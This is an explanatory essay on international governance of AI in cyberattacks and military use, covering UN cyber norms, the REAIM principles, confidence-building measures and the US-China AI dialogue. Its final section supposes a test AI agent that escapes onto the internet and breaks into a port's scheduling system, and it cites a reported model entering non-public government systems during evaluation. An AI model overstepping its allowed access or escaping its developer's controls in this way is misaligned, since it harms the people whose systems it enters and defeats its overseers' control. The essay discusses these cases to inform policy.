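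Brevia would need to rely more on other evidence, such as who paid for the servers, who gained from the blackout, what its own spies overheard and what records the hosting company kept. The model's developer might also have had records if Arden had used a commercial model, but it has none because Arden ran an open-weight model on rented machines. Costa Rica wants states to distinguish between technical, political and legal attribution. Brevia might trace the attack to particular machines within a day and publicly name Arden a week later, but never be able to prove that Arden was legally responsible.

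Russia wants to add a norm requiring states to provide evidence when they accuse one another. Innocent states would benefit, and AI makes it easier to accuse them by mistake. But the norm would also suit a government that expects to be accused, because its accusers often cannot publish their evidence without exposing their sources.

### From expert groups to a permanent forum

UN diplomacy on cyberattacks began in 1998, when Russia proposed a binding agreement. According to James Lewis's history in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026), the proposal failed to win consensus, and Russia then suggested a group of governmental experts. The first group met in 2004 and failed because the United States objected. The second agreed on a brief programme in 2010, the third expanded it in 2013, and the fourth produced the eleven norms in 2015. Lewis considers that agreement the high point of the process. Four of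 the six groups reached consensus on a report.

Only a limited number of countries sat in the expert groups, and Cuba still argues that the norms lack universal acceptance for that reason. The General Assembly then set up two open-ended working groups that all member states could join. The first ran from 2019 to 2021 and the second from 2021 to 2025. The second group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts the agreement to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, as one of the group's major outcomes. The Global Mechanism held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive session on 20–24 July.

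The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles. For four years it holds annual plenary meetings and meetings of two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and the other on capacity-building. In the fifth year, a conference reviews how the mechanism works. The thematic groups will first meet on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Decisions require consensus, as in the CCW. EU Cyber Direct points out that delegates used to compromise when a working group was about to expire, and a permanent body loses that pressure.

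States spent part of the July session arguing about procedure. Germany and South Korea wanted the first thematic group to discuss critical infrastructure and ransomware, which many countries had requested. China objected that choosing topics by their level of support turns consensus into a kind of vote, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening day. States also disagreed about outside experts. Of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, 50 were turned away because a single state can object without giving a reason. These exclusions could be especially damaging to discussions of AI, where companies and researchers know much that diplomats do not.

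The second working group had no mandate to deal with AI as a subject, but according to IISD, it noted in its final report the need to secure AI systems and their training data. Delegates went further in July. Australia feared that AI could help attackers choose targets for physical strikes, and the ICRC warned of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. Morocco said that the list of norms should not be fixed, because AI and other technologies are changing quickly. New Zealand wanted the Global Mechanism to consider only what AI means for cybersecurity, because other UN bodies already deal with AI more broadly. The chair of the Global Mechanism also co-chairs one of those bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but EU Cyber Direct expects the two sets of talks to run separately unless states deliberately connect them.

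### Why supporters want to apply the existing norms first

Supporters argue that the norms still fit. Brazil credits this to the drafters, who wrote about actions rather than particular technologies. A blackout endangers a hospital in the same way whether a person or an AI agent caused it. Many of the difficulties with Arden's agent concern the meaning of words such as "knowingly" and "reasonable", and states can settle those by adding guidance, as the experts did in 2021, without reopening the norms. Guidance would help less with accidental damage or general-purpose models, where the norms may have real gaps.

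Supporters also expect states to learn which gaps matter by applying the norms. Singapore argued that states can identify the gaps only once they have the capacity to do so. The second working group drafted a voluntary checklist of practical steps, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has finished one of its own. The EU has published an account of how it applies each norm, and the Netherlands would like other states to use it as a model for voluntary reporting. Lewis thinks the UN working group's checklist sets a low standard, with steps as basic as acknowledging receipt of a message.

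Trying to rewrite the norms is also tactically risky. The attempt could easily fail under the consensus rule, and states that dislike the present text could use the negotiations to weaken it. Kiribati fears that small countries would spend years on such negotiations while attacks continued.

Lewis agrees that new norms are out of reach for now but wants states to start discussing them. He notes that the eleven norms do not address cloud computing, big data or AI. He suggests, for example, that states agree not to place malware in each other's infrastructure in peacetime for later use. Under such a norm, Arden would already be at fault when its agent established itself in Brevia's control network, even if the agent never touched a breaker.

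Iran complains that the Global Mechanism's mandate covers both applying the norms and developing new ones, but that only the first has a proper process. The complaint has merit, because applying existing norms first can postpone new ones indefinitely if nobody says when there has been enough practice to judge. Kiribati suggests taking stock at the review conference, which at least sets a date. But that conference is not due until the fifth year of the cycle, and AI has changed a great deal in much less time.

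### The argument for a binding agreement

Several governments support a treaty on either cyberattacks or autonomous weapons but not both. Russia wants a treaty on cyberattacks but resists one on autonomous weapons. Ireland and New Zealand campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons but consider one on cyberattacks premature. The United States opposes both treaties.

Russia argues that voluntary norms leave each state free to decide what they mean and whether to follow them, and that only legal obligations can change this. It points to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which it initiated and which 78 countries had signed by July 2026. Iran adds that states would not have needed that convention if existing law were sufficient. Russia now proposes a second convention, on international information security, to prevent and settle conflicts between states. China called the draft a very good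 basis for discussion, and Venezuela also supports a binding framework. Cuba wants an agreement with permanent monitoring because it sees the rise in attacks as proof that voluntary norms are not enough.

Some of the replies were more about Russia than about treaties. Ukraine observed that Russia violates the UN Charter even though it is binding, and France regretted that the strongest advocates of a new treaty were violating existing law. The United States said that a binding agreement was impossible while some members were attacking others. These are good reasons to distrust the proposal's sponsor, but they don't work as arguments against binding rules in general, because they would also count against a treaty on autonomous weapons.

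Ireland made the stronger argument that there are gaps in states' shared understanding of the law but no clear evidence of significant gaps in the law itself. More than 100 states have now published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace, alone or through a regional group, so there is plenty of material to compare. Brazil and Cameroon would consider binding rules if further study showed a need for them.

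The cybercrime convention is also a weaker precedent than Russia suggests. It helps police pursue criminals, which most governments want anyway, while the second convention would have to restrain the governments themselves. Lewis writes for RUSI that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations, that outside inspection would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable, and that Russia wants to use an agreement to restrict speech. Russia's position on reporting does not help its case. It says it will discuss the checklist only if it stays voluntary and does not become a way for some states to report to others. That is consistent with its view that voluntary norms create no obligations, but states that doubt Russia's promises will want more reporting under a treaty.

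States do not even agree on how existing law applies. Cuba fears that if international humanitarian law (IHL) applied automatically in cyberspace, a government could treat a cyberattack as an armed attack and respond with military force. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, replied that applying IHL does not make war more likely and that failing to apply it leaves civilians less protected. Switzerland's argument is stronger, because the UN Charter governs the right to use force in self-defence, whereas IHL limits how the parties fight once a conflict has begun. Even so, the second working group's final report did not explicitly mention IHL. Governments are a long way from a detailed treaty if they cannot agree to state in writing that the law protecting a hospital in wartime also protects its computers.

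### What poorer states need

For Kiribati, the dispute over new rules is partly about staffing. The three people in its July delegation were also responsible for cybersecurity policy, incident response and legal work at home. Its delegate said the country had spent three years in the cybercrime negotiations and finished with networks "not one day better defended". Botswana likewise considers the choice between old and new norms less urgent than the digital divide.

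Applying even a simple norm takes many people. To act on Brevia's warning about a rented server, Corland needs a response team that answers at night, a law that lets the authorities order a hosting company to disconnect a machine, an engineer who can save the evidence first, and a diplomat who can tell Brevia what has happened. If any of these is missing, Corland may know about the attack and still fail to stop it. Dominioni and Persi Paoli report that states increasingly came to see capacity-building as a condition for applying the whole framework, not only as technical assistance.

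Brazil wants to bring the many existing training and aid programmes under the UN, so that countries can find them more easily and the help matches their priorities. It would first survey which programmes exist and how well they work. Delegations at the March session also called for a voluntary UN fund and an online portal, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The United States would rather emphasise what its own industry can offer. Cuba complains that sanctions keep some developing countries from getting the technology they need.

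Funding courses will not solve every problem. EU Cyber Direct notes that many delegations have no regular contact with the companies and researchers in their own countries, so they cannot use that expertise. It also warns that inequalities will accumulate in a permanent forum, where the same well-staffed governments can shape the agenda every year. Kiribati asked for the thematic groups to allow remote participation. Without it, a delegation based so far from New York would often be absent.

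Capacity-building has few opponents. Even China, which disputed much of the plan for the other thematic group, saw fairly clear agreement on the capacity-building group. But it is also a comfortable subject for powerful states, which have kept espionage out of the UN talks and discussed their own offensive operations only in general terms. A better-trained team in Corland can shut down a rented server sooner, but Arden's intelligence service can still rent another.

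## The case for voluntary principles on military AI

Armies already use AI that no treaty on autonomous weapons would cover. During the US-Israeli airstrikes on Iran between February and April 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, as Klare reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). A treaty on weapons that attack by themselves would not cover software that only recommends targets, schedules repairs or allocates shells to depots. The Netherlands and South Korea have led an effort to write voluntary principles for military AI as a whole, mainly through the REAIM summits on its responsible use.

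States can also agree on voluntary principles quickly. The REAIM summits produced three texts in three years, none of which needed ratification, whereas the much longer talks on autonomous weapons have yet to produce an instrument.

Supporters also note that how an army's AI performs in war depends heavily on contracts, test ranges and training courses, all of which a defence ministry can change without waiting for its rivals. The ministry has a selfish reason to do so, because a targeting system that mistakes buses for military vehicles wastes missiles as well as killing civilians. A promise to test such a system properly therefore requires less trust between rivals than a promise to give up a weapon.

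Some evidence suggests the texts have had this effect. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that UNIDIR ran in 2025 for the governments behind REAIM. Many African strategies that address military AI date from 2024 and 2025, and participants partly credited the REAIM consultations held in 2024. Other governments said the summits had informed their legal reviews of new weapons. But participants were describing their own progress to the summits' organisers, and the spread of AI would probably have prompted some of these strategies anyway.

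### What governments endorsed in A Coruña

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. Its outcome document, the REAIM *Pathways to Action*, is meant to put the principles of the first two summits into practice.

The *Pathways* hold states and individuals, not machines, responsible for their acts and omissions involving military AI, from a system's design to its retirement. Decision-support systems should support human judgement without replacing it. The degree of human involvement should suit the task, the setting and the operator's fatigue, but the text sets no minimum, so an officer who approved one target a minute might satisfy it. At the 2025 consultations, some participants asked whether "pressing a button" should count as human involvement.

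Governments should encourage clear chains of command, so that a particular person answers for each operation, and keep audit trails that let investigators reconstruct what happened. They should consider assessing a system's legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deploying it, and update the assessment as the system and the battlefield change. Operators and their commanders should learn a system's limitations as well as its capabilities, and practise with it before using it in operations.

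The national-security exceptions apply to the document's provisions on openness, which say that governments should share information about their policies, oversight and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security", and explore visits to each other's facilities on similar terms. Since the whole document is voluntary, these exceptions give governments no extra legal freedom. Their effect is political, because they let a government refuse to share anything and still claim to follow the text.

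No such exception covers testing, training or responsibility, but those commitments are weakly worded. Governments are to "consider" risk assessments, "promote" testing and "encourage" clear chains of command. The wording is firmer on legal reviews, which governments should "conduct", but only as their existing legal obligations require.

### From a paragraph to a purchase

A procurement officer could use the idea in paragraph 15 that armies should associate their systems with "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated".

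Suppose Brevia wants to buy a decision-support system that identifies Arden's military vehicles in drone footage, and the supplier advertises 98% accuracy. A Brevian officer first writes down the intended use, which is to find trucks and armoured vehicles in the border district, in winter, on roads that civilian buses also use. If the supplier measured the 98% on summer footage of a desert, the figure is of little use to Brevia.

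Next the officer sets a limit on errors and tests the system against it. Brevia's army films 300 local buses that the supplier has never seen, and the system flags none of them as military. By a standard statistical rule, the officer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, provided the test footage resembles what the drones will film in use. But if the drones film 2,000 buses a month, a system with an error rate just under 1% would flag almost 20 of them as targets each month. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, the officer would need to test about 3,000 buses without an error.

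The contract can then restrict the system to the task and conditions in which it passed, and require a new test after every update. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, advises buyers to find out who can update a system remotely, which country's laws bind the supplier and whether the buyer may audit it. A remote update can invalidate earlier test results. The officer can also test the operators. During training, instructors could mix false recommendations with real ones and count how many the operators approve, which would measure automation bias directly.

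None of these numbers comes from the *Pathways*, so Brevia could tolerate one bus in a hundred and Arden one in a thousand, and both could claim to follow paragraph 15. A government in a hurry could also test very little. UNIDIR simulated that pressure in an exercise at the consultations. Participants had two months to buy three AI systems, and each could prioritise only three of ten safeguards per system. For decision-support systems, they favoured regular legal reviews, access to the supplier's training and test data, and a duty on the supplier to keep the system reliable. Few chose independent third-party review, which some worried would endanger confidentiality. Many wanted to take over all maintenance of the systems they bought, although most of them conceded that they lacked the staff.

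### Three summits and a loss of support

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, compares support for the three summit texts.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
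| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the declaration, while Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* lists 45. Dawn leaves China out of the endorsers of both earlier texts, but RSIS counts it among those in The Hague. The 45 include Ukraine, which is using military AI in its war, and three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan. India and Israel are not on the list. Russia could not endorse the text at the summit because the organisers have not invited it since it invaded Ukraine.

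Politics explains part of the decline. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries advance quickly. Another reason, according to Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, is that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, fewer states will sign voluntary texts as the content becomes more useful, which is a milder version of the problem that has held back the treaty on autonomous weapons.

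The *Pathways* also leave out much of the advice of REAIM's own experts. The Netherlands had set up the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), which published its *Strategic Guidance Report* (2025) after 18 months of work. According to RSIS, the *Pathways* take up two of the report's five core recommendations, on grounding military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that keep people responsible. They omit the other three, which were a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS is not surprised, since nuclear-armed states resist any conditions on their arsenals and new forums cost money.

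### The US declaration and the UN talks

The United States led a parallel effort, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which resembles the REAIM texts. Endorsing states said they would, among other things, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, test systems for well-defined uses and keep the ability to switch them off. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the United States has suspended its work on the declaration despite considerable support among like-minded states. Other states can keep the measures they have already written into their procurement rules.

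The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly. They sponsored resolution 79/239 of 2024, under which the Secretary-General collected governments' views in a report in June 2025. They then sponsored resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States and Russia had both opposed it in committee (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The 167 states that voted for talks far outnumber the 45 that endorsed principles, partly because agreeing to talk commits a government to much less.

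The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026. The United States, which considers a UN role in governing AI a violation of national sovereignty, stayed away. Participants discussed proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, and Russia rejected any binding measure.

States agreed more about the forum. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many suggested an open-ended working group like those on cyberspace. China supported the idea. Russia said it could accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers, and it called REAIM "destructive". A consensus rule might bring in Russia and eventually the United States, but it would give each a veto. REAIM will continue alongside any UN process, since Kenya has offered to host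 a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

### What states outside the main military powers want

Most governments at UNIDIR's consultations expect to buy military AI from abroad rather than build it. They want guidance on responsible procurement, including what to demand of suppliers. They also want to know who pays when a system fails after the sale, because a poorer country may have no practical way to pursue a claim against a foreign company. Participants from several regions worried about systems trained on data from other countries' terrain and populations. Some criticised the earlier REAIM texts for paying too little attention to the gap between countries that develop AI and countries that can only buy it.

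States' fears differed by region. African states were especially concerned that armed groups would obtain AI, while several in West Asia and the Middle East worried that AI could speed the escalation of a conventional war to nuclear use. Many Latin American and Caribbean states wanted more emphasis on preventing harm. Some objected to describing greater lethality as an "opportunity". Some also objected to the mention of nuclear weapons in the Seoul text, which they feared might legitimise weapons their region has long sought to abolish, but some states in other regions saw REAIM as a good place to discuss AI and nuclear weapons informally.

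Many states would prefer to negotiate in the UN, where the rules of procedure are clear. A few first saw the Seoul text when they arrived at the summit. Others mentioned visa problems, the reliance on English and a sense that Western countries ran the process. Afina stresses that declining to endorse the text did not mean losing interest, since many of the states that declined kept coming to the consultations. Some could not endorse it because they had no national policy on military AI yet. This limits what the summits can achieve, because the governments that would gain most from a ready-made set of principles may be the least able to endorse one.

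### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain plans to seek a broader agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

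The plan concerns the most advanced AI and does not mention military use. It could still help armies that build on commercial models, because procurement officers who knew about a model's past failures could test for them. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, none of which endorsed the *Pathways*. Their presence could make the compact more influential than a REAIM text, or it could lead to an exemption for military AI.

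### Whether principles legitimise what they fail to restrain

Critics fear that voluntary principles make military AI respectable without limiting it. The *Pathways* open by saying that its responsible use "can and should contribute to international peace and security". A government could quote that line while fielding any system it liked. In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Privacy International reminded governments in Geneva that human rights law already binds them in war as well as peace, and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Some participants at the UNIDIR consultations also worried that states would apply a non-binding text unevenly and as they pleased.

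Good testing would not fully answer the critics, because it lowers the error rate but not the number of strikes. If better tests halve the share of strikes that hit the wrong people, but faster software triples the number of strikes, the number of mistaken strikes still rises by half. Nothing in the *Pathways* would limit that number.

Supporters can reply that US forces would probably have used Maven in Iran even if diplomats had written no principles. The *Pathways* also do not make any unlawful attack lawful, and governments that endorsed them have still sought stronger rules. Spain's list of endorsing states includes Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama, four of the seven states leading the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

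This is a good answer to the charge that the principles legitimise military AI, but a weaker answer to the charge that they fail to restrain it. The effects governments report are mostly new strategies, guidelines and reviews. Better evidence of restraint would be an army rejecting a system, or confining it to safer uses, because it failed a test. Under paragraph 18, armies should keep records that could provide such evidence, but no paragraph commits them to publishing any.

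## The case for confidence-building between rivals

The United States and China both declined to endorse the A Coruña principles in February 2026, but in September they agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither had to give up a weapon or accept a UN rule. Advocates of confidence-building measures (CBMs) think rivals can often make agreements of this kind even when they cannot agree on limits. Two states may be unable to settle a border dispute, for example, but neither wants a malfunctioning program to start a war.

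The American defence scholars Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Lauren Kahn argued in several papers in 2020 and 2021 for applying confidence-building measures to military AI. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab then held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) wrote up the workshop's ideas in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*. UNIDIR has concentrated on measures that many states could adopt together.

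### How information can prevent a war

Governments have to guess what a rival can do and means to do. Horowitz and Kahn, whose terms the workshop adopted, describe three ways AI can make those guesses worse. A system may malfunction, as when a navigation error sends one of Arden's patrol drones across the border. Leaders or operators may use a working system badly and inflame a crisis. Or a government may be unable to signal clearly because nobody can predict how its systems will behave. If Arden sends armed autonomous boats towards a disputed island as a warning, Brevia cannot know whether they will stop, and Arden may not be sure either.

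Confidence-building measures give rivals facts about each other that they would otherwise have to guess. They can prevent a war that neither side wants, but they do little if one side has already decided to invade.

Shoker and colleagues list several practical advantages of confidence-building measures (CBMs) over treaties. Fewer parties have to bargain, governments risk less of their reputation on a voluntary measure, and they can start small and add detail as the technology changes. CBMs can also cover software that is not a weapon but could still mislead a general, such as a model that summarises intelligence reports. Shoker and colleagues also see an advantage in how easily states can discard a CBM. This makes joining easier, but it also means a state can more easily abandon the measure in a crisis, when its rival needs it most.

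States disagree about how far such measures should go. In the talks on autonomous weapons, according to Puscas, the Non-Aligned Movement and Pakistan insisted that CBMs cannot replace binding rules, while Turkey wanted to give CBMs priority. Britain argued that a treaty could not replace CBMs and would need them anyway. Britain has a point, since even with a ban on drones that hunt people, Brevia would not know why a legal drone had crossed the border. But governments that oppose limits also have a reason to like CBMs, because agreeing to talk makes it easier to refuse anything more.

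### Messages in a crisis

A hotline carries messages between decision-makers and is usually staffed around the clock by duty officers. The 1963 link between Washington and Moscow was a telegraph line with a radio backup, so each side received written text it could translate carefully. Puscas notes that the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were on their way to help a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

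A hotline is too slow to stop two automatic systems from exchanging fire within microseconds, but it might prevent a second exchange. AI also makes it easier to forge a leader's voice or a video of troop movements. The workshop therefore included content provenance and watermarks, which help people check where a recording or image came from. Arden and Brevia would also need codes to prove that a message on the hotline was genuine.

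Incident notification requires more of the sender, which has to report trouble before its rival asks about it. Arden would tell Brevia when an Arden system had malfunctioned or escaped its operators' control, and Brevia would need both a diplomat and an engineer on duty to use the information. Deciding which incidents to report is difficult, because too low a threshold mixes important warnings with many trivial ones, while Arden's officials may spend the first hours debating whether they have to report anything if the threshold is too high.

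Private companies build most of the advanced models, so they may know about an incident long before their government does. An agreement between Arden and Brevia would therefore work poorly unless each government also required its own developers to report incidents quickly. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to consult its lawyers before reporting, which could delay the report.

The UN directory of points of contact, which opened in 2024, serves a similar purpose for cyber incidents among many more states. Each participating government names a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and UN staff periodically test whether they respond. If an attack on Brevia came from a server in Corland, Brevia would know whom to call. However, the directory does not oblige that person to help, and the entry may be out of date.

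### Rules for meetings at sea and in the air

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that some collided. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals and refrain from simulated attacks, such as pointing guns at a passing ship. The two governments also exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the number of ships on either side.

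Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. Such an agreement might have settled disputes like the one in December 2016, when a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines and kept it for five days. Arden and Brevia could agree on minimum distances between their drones and each other's crewed ships, on who may recover a drone that breaks down, and on which headquarters is responsible for it. Their navies could meet once a year to compare sensor records of close encounters.

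The 1972 agreement relied on captains, who could read a signal and use common sense, and who risked losing their command if they behaved recklessly. An autonomous boat follows the agreed rules only if its programmers have included them and its sensors recognise the situation. A well-tested boat would not break the rules out of anger or boredom, but its predictability could become a weakness. If Brevia knows that Arden's boats always turn away at 500 metres, it can use a few fishing vessels to herd them where it wants.

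Marking would let a crew tell what kind of vehicle it had met. An autonomous drone could show a particular light or broadcast a code that identified its owner and showed whether an operator was controlling it. Brevia's captain would then know not to read intent into a strange manoeuvre, and whom to call about it. Marking suits peacetime patrols much better than war, when a light would help the enemy aim. States could also cheat by changing the signal, and even an accurate signal may go out of date in a second if the drone switches from remote control to autonomy.

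### Exchanges in quieter times

Sharing test practices means telling a rival how one checks a system, for instance how testers simulate jamming or decide that an error rate is acceptable. Engineers from each side's test institutes would do most of the talking. Shoker and colleagues argue that this is feasible because research on a model's safety is partly separate from research on its performance, so states can share the safety research and withhold the performance research. The distinction is less clear for some tests. For example, Arden cannot show Brevia how it checks whether a model can break into a power grid without revealing something about how to break into one. If Arden shares the test questions, Brevia's developers could also train a model to pass them.

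Joint exercises give officials practice before a real crisis. In a table-top exercise, they talk through an invented incident and decide whom they would call and what they would order. The workshop also proposed collaborative red teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests "joint or parallel" scenario exercises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026. In a parallel exercise, each government would run the same scenario at home and share only its conclusions. Each would reveal less about how it makes decisions under pressure, but would also learn less about the other.

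In the Vienna Document of 1990, the members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) added on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information to the voluntary notices agreed at Helsinki. Under the 2011 version, a state gives 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks. It must also explain unusual military activities within 48 hours if another member asks.

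An adapted version could require notice of exercises that involve large numbers of autonomous weapons, and let foreign observers watch how operators supervise them. Counting these weapons would be less informative than counting tanks, because a software update can turn remotely controlled drones into autonomous ones overnight. The duty to explain unusual activity would be easier to adapt, since Brevia can ask why 300 drones have appeared near the border without knowing what software they run.

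The OSCE also offers a more modest model. In 2013 its members agreed to share lists of the terms they use for cyber issues, with the longer-term aim of producing a common glossary. The United States and China would benefit from a shared glossary, because they use different names for their new AI talks.

### The United States and China since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article credits the Geneva dialogue for this agreement. If that is right, the meeting had some effect even though it looked like a failure. But the two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

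The nuclear statement covers the launch decision but not the software that might inform it, such as systems that interpret early-warning data. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wants the two governments to work out detailed ways to assess and control the risks of such software, and to bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

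Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. The Chinese announcement gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. He also doubted there would be talks if China were ahead in AI, and spoke of spreading American best practices and values to the world, as reported in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had just taken the opposite position, that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", but she supported exchanges on incident reporting and on ways to evaluate models.

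On 20 September Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left export controls on chips out of the proposal. Leaving them out was probably wise, since neither side was likely to give way on chips in exchange for a hotline. Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) describes the results as a communication mechanism for AI incidents, another round of the dialogue in November, and a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. China's foreign ministry said only that the sides had "agreed to sign" the memorandum.

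The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use that term. China's ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The names matter less than the lack of a threshold for using the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for it or what each side would tell the other.

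In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He did not promise to slow AI development. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

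A week later the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The governments had not announced a separate date for the November round.

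Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He said competition over AI would not affect this agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting, which is some evidence that the two countries can keep such agreements separate from their competition over AI. At the same summit Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its security risks, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

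The Shenzhen pledge goes beyond nuclear weapons, but its meaning depends on the words "major" and "involved". Arden's attack on the power grid might comply with it, because an intelligence officer gave the agent its instructions. A bombing campaign might also comply if an officer approved each target after a glance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work in practice. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least publish a definition of an incident.

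### An agent in the port

Suppose a company in Arden is testing a new AI agent, and the agent gets onto the internet while looking for information to help it finish its task. At 2:10 in the morning it breaks into the system that schedules ships and cranes at Brevia's largest port, and loading stops. Brevia's navy uses the same port for ammunition, and Arden's troops are again on exercise near the border. The company notices at 3:00 and tells Arden's government at 4:30.

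The idea is plausible. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. This incident involved a civilian service in a country allied with the United States, not a rival's military system.

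Brevia's engineers can see by 4:00 that the intrusion comes from Arden. Arden's first message should go out within minutes of the company's report, even though the facts are incomplete. It should tell Brevia that:

- An AI agent from a named Ardenian company entered the port's scheduling system at 2:10, and Arden's government learned of this at 4:30.
- As far as Arden knows, no official or officer ordered the intrusion.
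- The company has shut down the servers it controls, but copies of the agent may be running elsewhere.
- Brevia can block the agent by using the attached list of internet addresses, account names and file signatures.
- Arden does not yet know whether the agent changed any data or reached other systems.
- Arden's troops near the border have received no new orders.
- A named duty officer will send another message in an hour, whether or not there is news.

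The phrase "as far as Arden knows" is important. If Arden flatly denied any official role and then discovered that an army laboratory had paid for the test, Brevia would have no reason to believe Arden's next message.

Arden would not share the model, describe everything it can do or explain how the model got past the company's controls. It might also conceal the vulnerability the agent used, especially if Arden's intelligence service uses the same one. That would be the most harmful omission, because Brevia needs the information to repair the port. Arden could compromise by telling Brevia which program to disconnect without saying why.

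Brevia would also keep secrets, including how much ammunition was waiting on the quay, how long the port could work without its computers, and whether its spies had seen the agent on the company's network before Arden called. In its first reply, Brevia could just confirm receipt, ask for the next update and, if true, state that its forces had received no orders to retaliate.

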